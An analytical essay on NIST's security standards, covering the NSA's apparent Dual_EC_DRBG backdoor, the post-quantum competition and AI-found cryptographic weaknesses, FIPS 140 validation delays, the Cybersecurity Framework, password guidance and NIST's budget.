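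Dual_EC_DRBG showed warning signs before NIST approved it. It was several orders of magnitude slower than the alternatives. In March 2006 the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper showing that the generator's output was slightly biased. A NIST researcher asked how the NSA had generated the default points and learned that the NSA had told people not to discuss it. The NSA argued that users could choose their own points, and that it needed NIST's approval for devices it already had. NIST looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, but it did not consider whether corruption was possible.

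In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly warned of a possible backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG at a major cryptography conference. NIST, ANSI and ISO all kept their standards in place, according to Project Bullrun, a website that collects research on the algorithm.

By then the generator was in commercial products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make it the default in a programming toolkit. The network equipment maker Juniper also used it. According to a Bloomberg report that Kostyuk and Landau cite, hackers linked to the Chinese government changed the parameters in Juniper's software in 2012, which gave them a backdoor into communications that Juniper's customers thought were secure.

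On 5 September 2013 newspapers published NSA documents, leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden, that described a programme to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. NIST reopened comments on its standard five days later, advised against using the generator that month, and removed it on 21 April 2014. NIST acted quickly after the leak, but the withdrawal came six years and eight months after Shumow and Ferguson's warning.

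Only the value of d would prove beyond doubt that the NSA had a backdoor, and nobody has published it. But the leaked documents, the payment to RSA Security and the refusal to discuss the points are strong evidence that it did.

### Pressure from an adviser required by law

The NSA wanted to be able to read other people's communications, whereas the computer manufacturers that resisted interface standards in the 1970s had a commercial motive. Federal law gave the NSA a place in the process by requiring NIST to consult it, under the 1987 Act and later under the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002. This was still capture, because the NSA used its position to weaken standards that Congress had ordered for protecting data.

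Congress had good reason to require NIST to consult the NSA, which knew far more about cryptography and whose advice on the DES tables was probably sound. But the NSA both makes and breaks codes, and because it kept so much of its reasoning secret, NIST couldn't easily tell whether a piece of advice was meant to make a standard stronger or easier to break.

Who represented the NSA also seems to have mattered. For years it sent someone from its intelligence-gathering side to the joint working group. In September 1997, the month of the formal AES call, the technical director of its defensive side became the group's co-chair. The NSA's interests were also changing, since it was putting more effort into breaking into networks and less into breaking codes.

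A new agreement in 2010 gave NIST a stronger formal position, but Dual_EC_DRBG remained approved for another three years. NIST's ability to check the NSA's advice was probably more important than the terms of the agreement. NIST had only four cryptographers when it approved the generator. But a lack of staff doesn't explain why NIST failed to act in 2007, when outsiders had already done the analysis. Kostyuk and Landau argue that it failed to act because it did not expect the NSA to behave as an adversary.

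### The 2014 review and the dispute over NIST's recovery

In spring 2014 NIST asked a panel of outside experts to review how it developed cryptographic standards. The panel concluded that NIST could keep consulting the NSA but had to be able to assess and reject its advice, which would require more in-house expertise. Ronald Rivest, a panel member and co-inventor of RSA, wanted all communications with the NSA about standards to be in writing and on the public record.

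By 2019, NIST had more than tripled its number of cryptographers. Under the procedure it published in 2016, it accepts only written contributions to a proposed standard and names any agency, including the NSA, that helps develop one. This appears narrower than what Rivest asked for. When someone requests records of NIST's work with the NSA, both agencies normally review them and may remove exempt information, including the names of NSA staff.

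Kostyuk and Landau consider the recovery a success. They credit NIST's quick response, its clearer rules and the goodwill it had earned with AES. Their main evidence is that leading cryptographers kept working with NIST. Researchers from 25 countries submitted 82 algorithms to its next big project, which sought encryption that could resist quantum computers.

In April 2014, Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had won a court case against the US government over publishing encryption code, criticised the "reckless pace" at which NIST issued standards, which he thought left too little time to examine them. He also suspected that NIST and the NSA had a private channel. Kostyuk and Landau describe him as largely an outlier.

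Participation is weaker evidence of trust than Kostyuk and Landau suggest. They argue that no other organisation could take over NIST's role. One cryptographer told them that if NIST chose his or her algorithm, it would be used all over the world, which is a reason to take part even without trusting NIST. Landau and one of the experts whose praise the article cites had both served on a federal board that advises on computer security.

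Bernstein's complaint about speed fits part of what happened in 2006, when Gjøsteen's paper reached NIST after the comment deadline but before NIST had finished editing the standard. But haste can't explain why NIST left the generator in place for six years after the 2007 warning. Bernstein's suspicion of a private channel is harder to answer, because outsiders still depend on NIST's staff to follow the new rules. The new procedure is clearly better than the one under which NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, but anyone outside the two agencies would struggle to show that it is working.

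### Why encryption is an exceptional case

Choi attributes the success of the encryption standards to their narrow subject, a single mathematical function. This narrowness makes candidates easier to compare. It also lets a laboratory check a finished product by giving it a set of inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones.

Choi argues that NIST's reputation and legal powers were not enough to explain the success of its cryptography standards. If they were, NIST should have been able to maintain successful standards in other areas of software too. When Choi wrote, only nine FIPS remained in force, and six of them concerned cryptography.

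Choi gives less weight to other reasons. A sender and a receiver have to use the same algorithm, so everyone benefits from agreeing on one, whereas two companies can write compatible programs without documenting their code in the same way. Academic cryptographers also build their careers on breaking algorithms, so NIST got years of expert testing on AES for free. Few other kinds of software would probably attract as much unpaid testing from qualified people.

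Yet Clipper failed despite its narrow subject and well-designed algorithm, because hardly anyone wanted to use it. Dual_EC_DRBG was also narrow and testable, but the weakness was in the standard itself, so a product that implemented it perfectly would have passed a laboratory's checks and still been weak.

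## Post-quantum cryptography and the testing of encryption products

AES protects data only if the sender and receiver already share a key. Strangers, such as a shopper and a bank, agree on one through public-key cryptography, in which each side has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that it keeps secret. The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or published software. Most public-key systems depend on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. NIST began looking for replacements in 2016, using much the same open format as the AES competition.

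### Why quantum computers are a threat

An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so the product is 33. To encrypt the number 4 with a public exponent of 3, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The key's owner decrypts it with a private exponent, 7, by dividing 31⁷ by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate the private exponent, since 3 × 7 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Real keys commonly use products of about 600 digits, and no published method lets an ordinary computer factor one in a practical amount of time.

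In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method for a quantum computer that relies on a repeating pattern. Take the powers of 5 and keep only the remainders after dividing by 33:

5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, and then 5 again

The pattern repeats every ten steps. At the fifth step, halfway through, the remainder is 23. Its neighbours, 22 and 24, share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, and those are the two primes. With a 600-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find its length in a manageable number of steps. A version of the same method recovers s from P and sP on an elliptic curve. AES has no comparable weakness, and longer keys are enough to protect it.

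Microsoft and other companies have warned that a quantum computer large enough to break current encryption could appear within five years (Coker 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). Some data is at risk sooner, because an adversary can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

### The competition

NIST started the competition without an order from Congress, under its general responsibility for federal computer security. Congress passed a law on post-quantum cryptography six years later. NIST asked for algorithms that run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that no one knows how to solve with a quantum computer.

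| Date | Stage | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST issues the call | |
| November 2017 | Submissions close | 82 |
| December 2017 | First round begins | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round begins | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round begins | 15 |
| July 2022 | NIST selects four algorithms and sends four others to a fourth round | 8 |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes standards for three of the four it selected | |
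| March 2025 | NIST selects HQC from the fourth round | |

Researchers broke several of the first-round candidates within weeks, as NIST had expected. Two later breaks were more worrying because the algorithms had survived years of study. Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed in February 2022 that he could recover one of its keys in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE entered the fourth round on 5 July 2022, and by the end of that month two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium had shown that they could break it in about an hour on a conventional computer.

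NIST took seven years and eight months to go from its call for post-quantum algorithms to the first standards, compared with just under five years for AES. The extra time was useful because on the AES schedule NIST would have finished in late 2021, before anyone had broken Rainbow or SIKE. It might not have chosen either algorithm. SIKE was only a reserve candidate, but Rainbow had a real chance of being selected.

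Of the three standards, FIPS 203 covers key establishment, in which two computers agree on a key, and FIPS 204 and 205 cover signatures. FIPS 203 and 204 both depend on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is very hard to find the point nearest to a given position. One advance in the mathematics of lattices could therefore weaken both standards.

NIST has been slow to finish the alternatives. In July 2022 it selected a fourth algorithm, FALCON, which also uses lattices, but NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), a web page updated in June 2026, still listed the FALCON standard as in development. SecurityWeek reported that NIST expected to finish the standard for HQC, which doesn't use lattices, in 2027.

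NIST opened a second competition for signatures in September 2022 to find designs that don't depend on lattices like those in its existing standards. It accepted 40 candidates and had cut them to nine by May 2026. The Quantum Insider's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Signature Algorithms to Third Round* (2026) said the next round would take about two years, so a standard is unlikely before 2028.

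### The law and the retirement dates

The Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act became law in December 2022, after NIST had chosen its first four algorithms. The Act set no deadline for NIST, but it required the Office of Management and Budget to have agencies list their vulnerable systems. The Office also had to issue guidance on migration within a year of NIST's first standards, which meant by August 2025.

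President Trump set firmer dates in Executive Order 14412, signed on 22 June 2026. Citing the same section of the law, the order gave the budget office 90 days to issue guidance with deadlines for agencies' most sensitive systems. According to the Federal Register text, those systems must use post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The deadlines do not apply to national security systems, which the NSA oversees. The order also calls for a purchasing rule that would hold contractors to NIST's standards by the end of 2030. It provides no funding, and agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations".

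NIST set out its own timetable in October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which identified the old algorithms and their replacements. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Deprecation means an agency may keep using an algorithm at its own risk. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* that NIST will ban the old algorithms after 2035. An agency could therefore keep RSA in its less sensitive systems for 11 years after NIST published the replacements.

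### How long SHA-1 took to retire

NIST's record with SHA-1 suggests even the later date may be hard to meet. SHA-1 is a hash function, a formula that turns a file of any size into a 160-bit fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers the fingerprint instead of the whole file. If an attacker can produce a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second.

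Finding a collision in a well-designed 160-bit hash function should take about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 a team led by the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced a theoretical attack that needed about 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer.

| Date | Event | Years since the theoretical attack |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Wang's team announces the theoretical attack | 0 |
| End of 2013 | NIST stops allowing agencies to create signatures with SHA-1 | 9 |
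| February 2017 | Google and a Dutch research institute produce the first collision | 12 |
| December 2022 | NIST announces a final cut-off | 18 |
| End of 2030 | The cut-off takes effect | 26 |

NIST stopped the most dangerous use of SHA-1 more than three years before the first collision, so the slow retirement probably did less damage than one might expect from a 26-year process. Some of the remaining uses do not depend on collisions being hard to find. NIST had published the replacement, SHA-2, in 2002, so the delay was not due to a missing standard. Retirement was slow because old products and file formats still relied on SHA-1. When NIST announced the final date, it advised vendors to submit their updated products for testing early, since a backlog often builds up before a deadline.

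Replacing RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography is a larger job than replacing SHA-1. The new algorithms have bigger keys or signatures, and engineers must fit them into web browsers, payment systems and hardware that may stay in service for decades.

### AI and the pace of attack

These timetables rested on the assumption that the main threat was a future quantum computer. In 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses that this assumption did not cover.

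HAWK was one of the nine candidates in NIST's second signature competition. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For an algorithm with 128-bit strength, that would reduce an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, close to the number needed for the first SHA-1 collision.

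HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing to develop and check an attack on it. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that the people involved mostly managed the project and verified calculations, and supplied little cryptographic expertise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the work affected no production systems. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, which left eight candidates.

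The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that AI has become good at finding weaknesses in cryptography at almost the best possible time. He reasoned that because so many new standards are under review, AI can expose the weak ones early and give people more confidence in the rest, unless it undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on. HAWK supports his argument, since it was eliminated from the competition before anyone had to replace a product.

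The argument is weaker for algorithms that NIST has already standardised. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattices, including a new quantum attack on some lattice problems of the kind that underlie FIPS 203 and 204. A group of outside cryptographers assessed the results the same day in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. But they thought improvements were likely, and strongly recommended that NIST prioritise standards based on other designs, even less efficient ones. NIST had started on such designs years earlier, but most were still years from completion.

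In a more serious announcement that week, on 5 December, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and would not publish their methods. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies brought forward their switch to post-quantum encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare had earlier chosen 2029, already ahead of the federal deadlines.

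The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026) collects these unconfirmed guesses. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had heard from a reliable source that the problem was in P-256, a widely used elliptic curve that NIST approved. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

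NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their transition and called for a reassessment of how long the older algorithms will remain adequate. Soghoian points out that NIST's statement of confidence seems to refer to Anthropic's published lattice results, and that NIST did not address the undisclosed findings.

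NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring old algorithms. It had spent almost two years turning its draft timetable into the final version of 27 October, and just over five weeks later it was preparing to replace that version. NIST could hardly have predicted the discoveries, but retirement dates as late as 2035 leave little margin for such surprises.

The discoveries also brought back the secrecy problem from the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. Soghoian found the NSA a more useful source of technical information than NIST, and understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. He cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' cryptography research with AI and proposed rules for future work that would require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at any findings. The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was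 in 2006, because publishing a flaw in widely used encryption would help attackers before defenders could switch. But outsiders again cannot check what the government tells them.

### Testing under FIPS 140

After a new algorithm is published, federal agencies still need products that use it. FIPS 140 requires agencies to protect sensitive unclassified data with certified cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data and manage the keys. A module may be a chip, a program or a whole device. A 2002 law ended agency heads' power to waive the requirement.

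NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages of review after a laboratory finishes its work. The whole process goes roughly as follows:

1. The vendor pays an accredited private laboratory to test the module and write a report.
2. The laboratory submits the report and pays a fee to NIST.
3. Reviewers from the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian government, read the report and send back questions.
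4. The laboratory and vendor answer them, and the programme issues a certificate.

Besides checking that the algorithms give correct outputs, the review covers areas such as how the product stores its keys, checks itself for faults and resists tampering. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the process can cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months.

A certificate covers one version of a module, so when a vendor patches a security flaw, the patched version has no certificate. NIST has a quicker route for approving fixes to publicly known flaws, but until it approves the change, an agency may have to choose between a certified module with a flaw and a safer one without a certificate. The rule is sensible because a small change to the code can introduce a serious error, but it also discourages the quick updates that good security requires.

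Vendors also release software faster than the programme can certify it. Geomys, a company that maintains a module for the programming language Go, had released a new version and completed the algorithm and functional tests. But it couldn't submit the module to NIST until its source of random numbers received a separate certificate.

### Eighteen years between versions

NIST published FIPS 140-2 in May 2001 and its revision, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019, almost 18 years later. It had started the revision in 2005 and issued drafts in 2007 and 2009, but it ultimately adopted an international standard from 2012, which was already seven years old when FIPS 140-3 came out.

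FIPS 140-3 was also slow to come into use. By February 2024, almost five years after NIST published it, only 19 modules had completed validation under it, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. Corsec sells help with certification, so it benefits when the process looks difficult, but NIST acknowledged problems with the length of the queue that same month.

The validation queue was already long in 2013. SafeLogic's *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue* put the wait at 7.5 months in May of that year and at 10 months by autumn, when a government shutdown stopped the work. ABI Research later reported a wait of nearly two years before a review could begin.

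On 21 September 2026 the remaining certificates under the older version, FIPS 140-2, lost their active status. Agencies may keep such modules in existing systems, but new federal purchases require an active 140-3 certificate, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*. A vendor still waiting for validation could therefore lose federal sales through no fault of its own. Modules for the post-quantum standards, which need the same reviewers, were arriving at the same time.

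### What NIST did about the queue

NIST first tried to clear the backlog in February 2024 by offering interim validation to modules that laboratories had submitted before that year. Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory, told a conference that this had not significantly reduced waiting times. He counted 236 modules in process in late September 2025 and seven certificates issued in August and September. At that pace, the programme would have needed more than five years to clear the list. He estimated that the programme had about 15 people.

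NIST then limited some reviews, including those of simple software modules, to selected parts of the report. It aimed to cut the wait to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by mid-2026. It has also been building a system to automate more of the validation work, but atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes a project still producing status reports, though it had opened a demonstration server.

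By late 2026 the wait for a reviewer had mostly disappeared. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November contains 181 modules, 172 of them with details:

| Status on 30 November 2026 | Modules |
|---|---|
| NIST's programme is reviewing the report | 69 |
| The laboratory is answering comments | 52 |
| NIST's programme is considering the answers | 19 |
| The report is waiting for a reviewer | 13 |
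| The laboratory must resubmit | 13 |
| Payment or final steps | 6 |

Nine of the 13 modules waiting for a reviewer had joined the queue since late October. The other four had waited since 2025, but all came from the SK hynix group, so the delay may be specific to that manufacturer. All 69 modules under review had entered review on or after 30 July.

SafeLogic's experience with a single module was similar. On 19 May 2026 it submitted a module that supports post-quantum encryption (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). By 18 November the programme had reviewed the module and was considering the laboratory's answers. The module still had no certificate after six months, but under the old queue its review might not have begun until 2028.

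Shorter reviews probably account for most of the improvement. Lower demand doesn't seem to explain it, since NIST's *IUT List*, which covers modules still in laboratory testing, had 226 entries in late November 2026, compared with 243 when Lawlor counted them 14 months earlier. But a narrower review may miss more mistakes, and NIST's review is the main independent check on the work of the laboratories, which vendors choose and pay.

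Much of the remaining delay is outside NIST's control and comes from laboratory testing and waiting for laboratories to answer questions. The June 2026 executive order addresses NIST's part of the delay. It requires NIST to revise the programme within 180 days, by 19 December 2026, to speed up validations.

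## Federal security controls and the Cybersecurity Framework

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002, which stopped agency heads from waiving FIPS 140, covered far more than encryption. It required NIST to write security standards for all federal computer systems except national security systems. An agency that encrypts its data correctly still has to decide who may log in, how often to back up its files and how soon to repair a software flaw, and a contest between algorithms could not settle those decisions.

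In 2013 President Obama asked NIST for similar but voluntary guidance for private companies. NIST drew on much of the same material for both sets of guidance, so comparing them gives a fair idea of what difference it makes when guidance is legally binding.

### How the binding rules fit together

NIST carried out the 2002 Act with three documents that an agency uses in order. FIPS 199, published in February 2004, requires the agency to give each system three ratings, for the harm that would follow if someone leaked its data, altered the data or made the system unavailable. Each rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm, or high for severe or catastrophic harm. FIPS 200, from March 2006, gives the whole system the highest of its three ratings and sets minimum requirements in 17 areas, such as access control and staff training. SP 800-53 then lists the controls, or specific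 safeguards, with a starting set for each rating.

In a payroll system, leaked bank details or false payments would do serious harm, but a one-day outage would do little. The ratings are moderate, moderate and low, so the system counts as moderate. The agency starts from the moderate set of controls and adjusts it to fit the system.

NIST Special Publications are normally advisory, but SP 800-53 binds agencies because FIPS 200 requires them to choose their controls from it. NIST can therefore change the controls without reissuing FIPS 200, and it had revised them five times by 2020.

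| Version of SP 800-53 | Date | Time since the last version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | February 2005 | |
| Revision 1 | December 2006 | 1 year 10 months |
| Revision 2 | December 2007 | 1 year |
| Revision 3 | August 2009 | 1 year 8 months |
| Revision 4 | April 2013 | 3 years 8 months |
| Revision 5 | September 2020 | 7 years 5 months |

The gaps between revisions grew, but even the longest is well under half the 18 years between versions of FIPS 140. NIST also makes smaller updates, such as one in August 2025 that added controls on software patches. The full set of three documents took three years and three months from the Act, close to the three years the bureau had estimated in the 1970s for a standard it wrote alone.

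### A framework in twelve months

Because Congress had failed to pass a cybersecurity bill in 2012, the White House issued Executive Order 13636 in February 2013. The order directed NIST to write a voluntary framework, not a new FIPS, for critical infrastructure such as power and banking. NIST was to use voluntary consensus standards and industry practice "to the fullest extent possible".

NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework on 12 February 2014, a year after the order. Choi suggests that the short deadline may explain why the document so closely resembles the risk-management method NIST had already developed under the 2002 Act. In December 2014 Congress wrote NIST's role into law, so a later president could not end it just by revoking the order. A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use the Framework, but it remains voluntary for everyone else. NIST revised the Framework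 slightly in April 2018 and substantially in February 2024.

The Framework originally sorted security work into five functions: identify risks, protect against attacks, detect them, respond and recover. The 2024 version added a sixth, govern, which covers how an organisation sets its priorities. An organisation writes a Current Profile of what it does now and a Target Profile of what it wants to do, and chooses which of the Framework's items to include. It can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", according to how formal its procedures are.

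### One control worked through

Choi uses an item labelled RS.MI-3 in the 2018 version to show how much the Framework leaves open. It belongs to the "respond" function and asks that an organisation either mitigate newly identified vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. For details it refers to three controls in SP 800-53. They call for monitoring, a regular risk assessment and the repair of genuine flaws, but each has blanks that the organisation fills in for itself. Two invented hospitals might fill them in like this:

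| Blank | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it checks its chosen security metrics | Daily | Yearly |
| How often it updates its risk assessment | Every 6 months | Every 3 years |
| How soon it repairs a flaw | Within 14 days | Within a year |

Both hospitals could say they follow RS.MI-3. Hospital B could even leave a flaw unrepaired, as long as it recorded the decision.

SP 800-53 leaves the same values blank for federal agencies, so legal force alone does not supply the numbers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has supplied one for some flaws. It keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. Civilian agencies must repair those within two weeks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). An auditor can check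 compliance by comparing dates. The vagueness of RS.MI-3 is therefore partly a choice, at least for the most dangerous flaws.

### Do the frameworks measure anything?

Choi criticises the Framework for having no minimum requirements, as well as no concrete metrics. Any organisation can say it has adopted the Framework without changing what it does, and two organisations that both call themselves Tier 1 may have nothing measurable in common. NIST resists the idea that anyone can be "compliant" with the Framework. Choi makes the same objection to NIST's later AI Risk Management Framework.

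Supporters of the Framework point to its wide adoption. The US Chamber of Commerce told NIST in 2022 that much of the business community supported it, and legal scholars whom Choi cites found it to be the framework that most small and medium-sized businesses use. But one would expect a document that requires nothing to be popular, and the Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for stricter rules.

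The common vocabulary is a more solid benefit. A bank can ask all its suppliers about the same items, and a small firm without security staff gets a list of things it might have overlooked. Choi accepts that the frameworks provide a shared lexicon, but he thinks they offer no more than that.

There are also serious arguments for flexibility. A hospital and a pipeline operator face different threats, and repairing a flaw quickly can be dangerous if the patch might shut down essential equipment. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whom Choi cites, warns that organisations may game rules based on measured outcomes, and argues that such rules work badly when the regulated organisations differ widely and the regulator can't measure results. These are good reasons not to impose one repair time on everybody, but weaker reasons for having no minimum at all. Choi points out that NIST has not used its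 revisions to add objective metrics.

A small experiment supports Choi's broader claim that software security is hard to measure. The industry's standard scoring system, which turns a set of answers about a vulnerability into a severity score, is one of the better-defined measures in the field. Yet when pairs of specialists at the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General separately scored 69 vulnerabilities, their answers matched completely for only 8. The test was strict, because a difference on any one answer counted as a mismatch even if the final scores were close. NIST also said its own analysts train for several months and double-check their scores.

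Choi considers several reasons why a measurement agency would write such documents. NIST may want to avoid stifling new technology, or may be following the federal preference for private standards. He gives more weight to the failure of its software guidelines in the 1980s, which taught the agency that there was no expert consensus to write down. The wording of the 2013 order probably explains more than he suggests. It gave NIST a year to assemble existing industry practice, and NIST did so. Choi answers that federal policy lets NIST write its own standard where no private one exists. That is true, but a year would have been very little time to write one.

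### What auditors found under the binding law

Making security standards legally binding has not ensured good security at federal agencies. The 2002 Act requires an independent evaluation of each agency's security every year, usually by its inspector general. GAO reported in 2022 that inspectors general had judged the security programmes of only 7 of 23 large civilian agencies effective in fiscal year 2020. GAO also found that the ratings needed to be more consistent and precise, so the exact number is less reliable than the general picture.

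Critics whom Choi cites say the Act became a "paperwork drill", in which agencies documented their controls instead of improving them. They also say that enforcement was lax and that the Act ignored the underlying problem of poor software. The inspectors' ratings fit this complaint but can't confirm it, because they mostly measure how well an agency runs its programme, which doesn't determine whether it suffers a breach.

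The critics also cite the rise in security incidents at federal agencies, which by one count was more than 1,120% between fiscal years 2006 and 2014. Another count showed a 250% rise between 2007 and 2009. These figures are weak evidence of whether the Act worked. An agency that monitors its networks better will detect more attacks, so the count can rise whether security improves or worsens. Agencies were also putting more of their work online while attackers became more active. Nobody can say how many incidents there would have been without the Act unless there is a similar group of organisations, not covered by it, to compare.

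A better test would compare the damage to organisations that followed the controls closely with the damage to those that did not. Choi says there is no clear evidence that failing to follow a NIST framework leads to worse outcomes. This leaves the frameworks' benefits unproven, but it does not show that they have none.

### Microsoft and the Secure Software Development Framework

In May 2021, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 brought NIST back to how to write good software, a subject on which it had failed in the 1980s. The order assigned NIST many tasks, including defining "critical software" and secure development practices. NIST's main response was version 1.1 of the Secure Software Development Framework, published in February 2022.

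This framework recommends that software makers prepare their staff and tools, protect their code from tampering, produce well-secured code and respond to vulnerabilities. It advises them to follow all secure coding practices that are "appropriate" to the programming language and the organisation's requirements. It sets no deadline for repairing a flaw and does not specify when a company must warn its customers or recall a product.

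Choi says that Microsoft led the work to prevent more rigid alternatives, and that the result resembles the company's own method, the Security Development Lifecycle. If so, a company that sells software to much of the federal government helped shape the standard for judging its products. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud service, which cast doubt on the company's own security.

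The evidence for capture is weaker here than in the NSA's case. Choi cites no document showing Microsoft's motive, whereas leaked records exposed the NSA's. Microsoft also had decades of experience improving its software's security, so NIST had good reason to listen to it. The framework cites private standards from several organisations, and these leave just as much to the developer's judgement. Choi doubts that industry pressure explains NIST's general approach, because its software guidelines were already loose in the 1980s, before the law directed it to defer to private bodies. Microsoft probably influenced the framework's structure and wording, but NIST might well have written something equally flexible without it.

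### Password advice that lasted thirteen years

Choi would like standards specific enough to test, but much of NIST's specific advice on passwords was wrong. SP 800-63, first published in 2004, covers how agencies verify the identity of people who log in. Its appendix estimated the strength of passwords in bits, like that of encryption keys. A user-chosen password of eight characters got 18 bits. If the system also required capitals and characters other than letters, it got another 6, as if an attacker would need 2^6, or 64, times as many guesses.

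Many people put the capital letter first in their passwords and a number or exclamation mark last, and attackers learned to try those patterns early. Organisations also made their staff change passwords every few months, and many people just changed a digit.

NIST revised SP 800-63 in 2011 and 2013 but kept the 2004 appendix. In June 2017 it reversed the appendix's advice and recommended that agencies not require mixtures of characters or routine password changes. It also told them to reject passwords that appear on lists of common or stolen ones. In 2025 it prohibited the two requirements it had recommended against. Bill Burr, who wrote the appendix, has said he regrets much of it.

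Burr had little data on real passwords when he wrote the appendix, so the original mistake is understandable. The delay in correcting it is harder to excuse, because from about 2009 researchers had millions of leaked passwords to study and soon showed how predictable people's choices were. By 2017, companies that NIST has no power over had adopted the old rules in their own policies, and a new edition of SP 800-63 could not remove them.

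### Ohio turns guidance into a legal defence

Voluntary guidance can also come to have legal effects that NIST did not plan. Ohio's 2018 safe harbour for businesses sued over data breaches was the first such US law, according to a lawyer whom Choi cites. To use the defence, a business must create, maintain and comply with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The law lists six frameworks, and the first three are NIST documents, including the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53.

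Suppose someone steals customer records from an Ohio retailer and the customers sue. The retailer argues that its security plan reasonably conforms to the Cybersecurity Framework. The court must then decide what conforming means when each organisation can choose its own targets under the Framework. The retailer's plan might allow a year to repair flaws, but the Framework itself contains no time limit for the judge to compare that with.

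The words "reasonably conforms" give a court some room to reject a plan that exists only on paper, and the requirement to comply with the plan prevents a retailer from ignoring its own deadlines. But that requirement may also make the defence easier to prove for a business with modest targets than for one that sometimes misses ambitious targets. Other scholars have proposed the reverse, making software companies automatically liable for any practice on a list of the worst ones. A court could apply such a list more easily, because experts agree more about what is clearly bad than about what is good enough.

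When NIST revises a framework, Ohio's safe harbour gives businesses a year to adapt their programmes to the new version. This avoids the common problem, seen in OSHA's forklift rule, of tying the law to an old edition.

### NIST's budget and staff since 2024

All these documents depend on a fairly small agency, and its total budget is a misleading guide to how much it can do. NIST (2026) reported the following amounts, in millions of dollars, in slides for its advisory committee. The last column shows earmarks, which are funds that Congress directed to particular outside projects.

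| Fiscal year | Total | Research and laboratories | Earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,460.0 | 857.2 | 303.0 |
| 2025 | 1,157.0 | 857.2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 1,847.1 | 843.9 | 663.2 |

The total rose by 60% in 2026, but funding for NIST's research programme, which pays for its standards work, fell by $13 million. Congress rejected the administration's request for much deeper cuts, which would have given the entire agency $832 million in 2026, according to slides that NIST presented in 2025.

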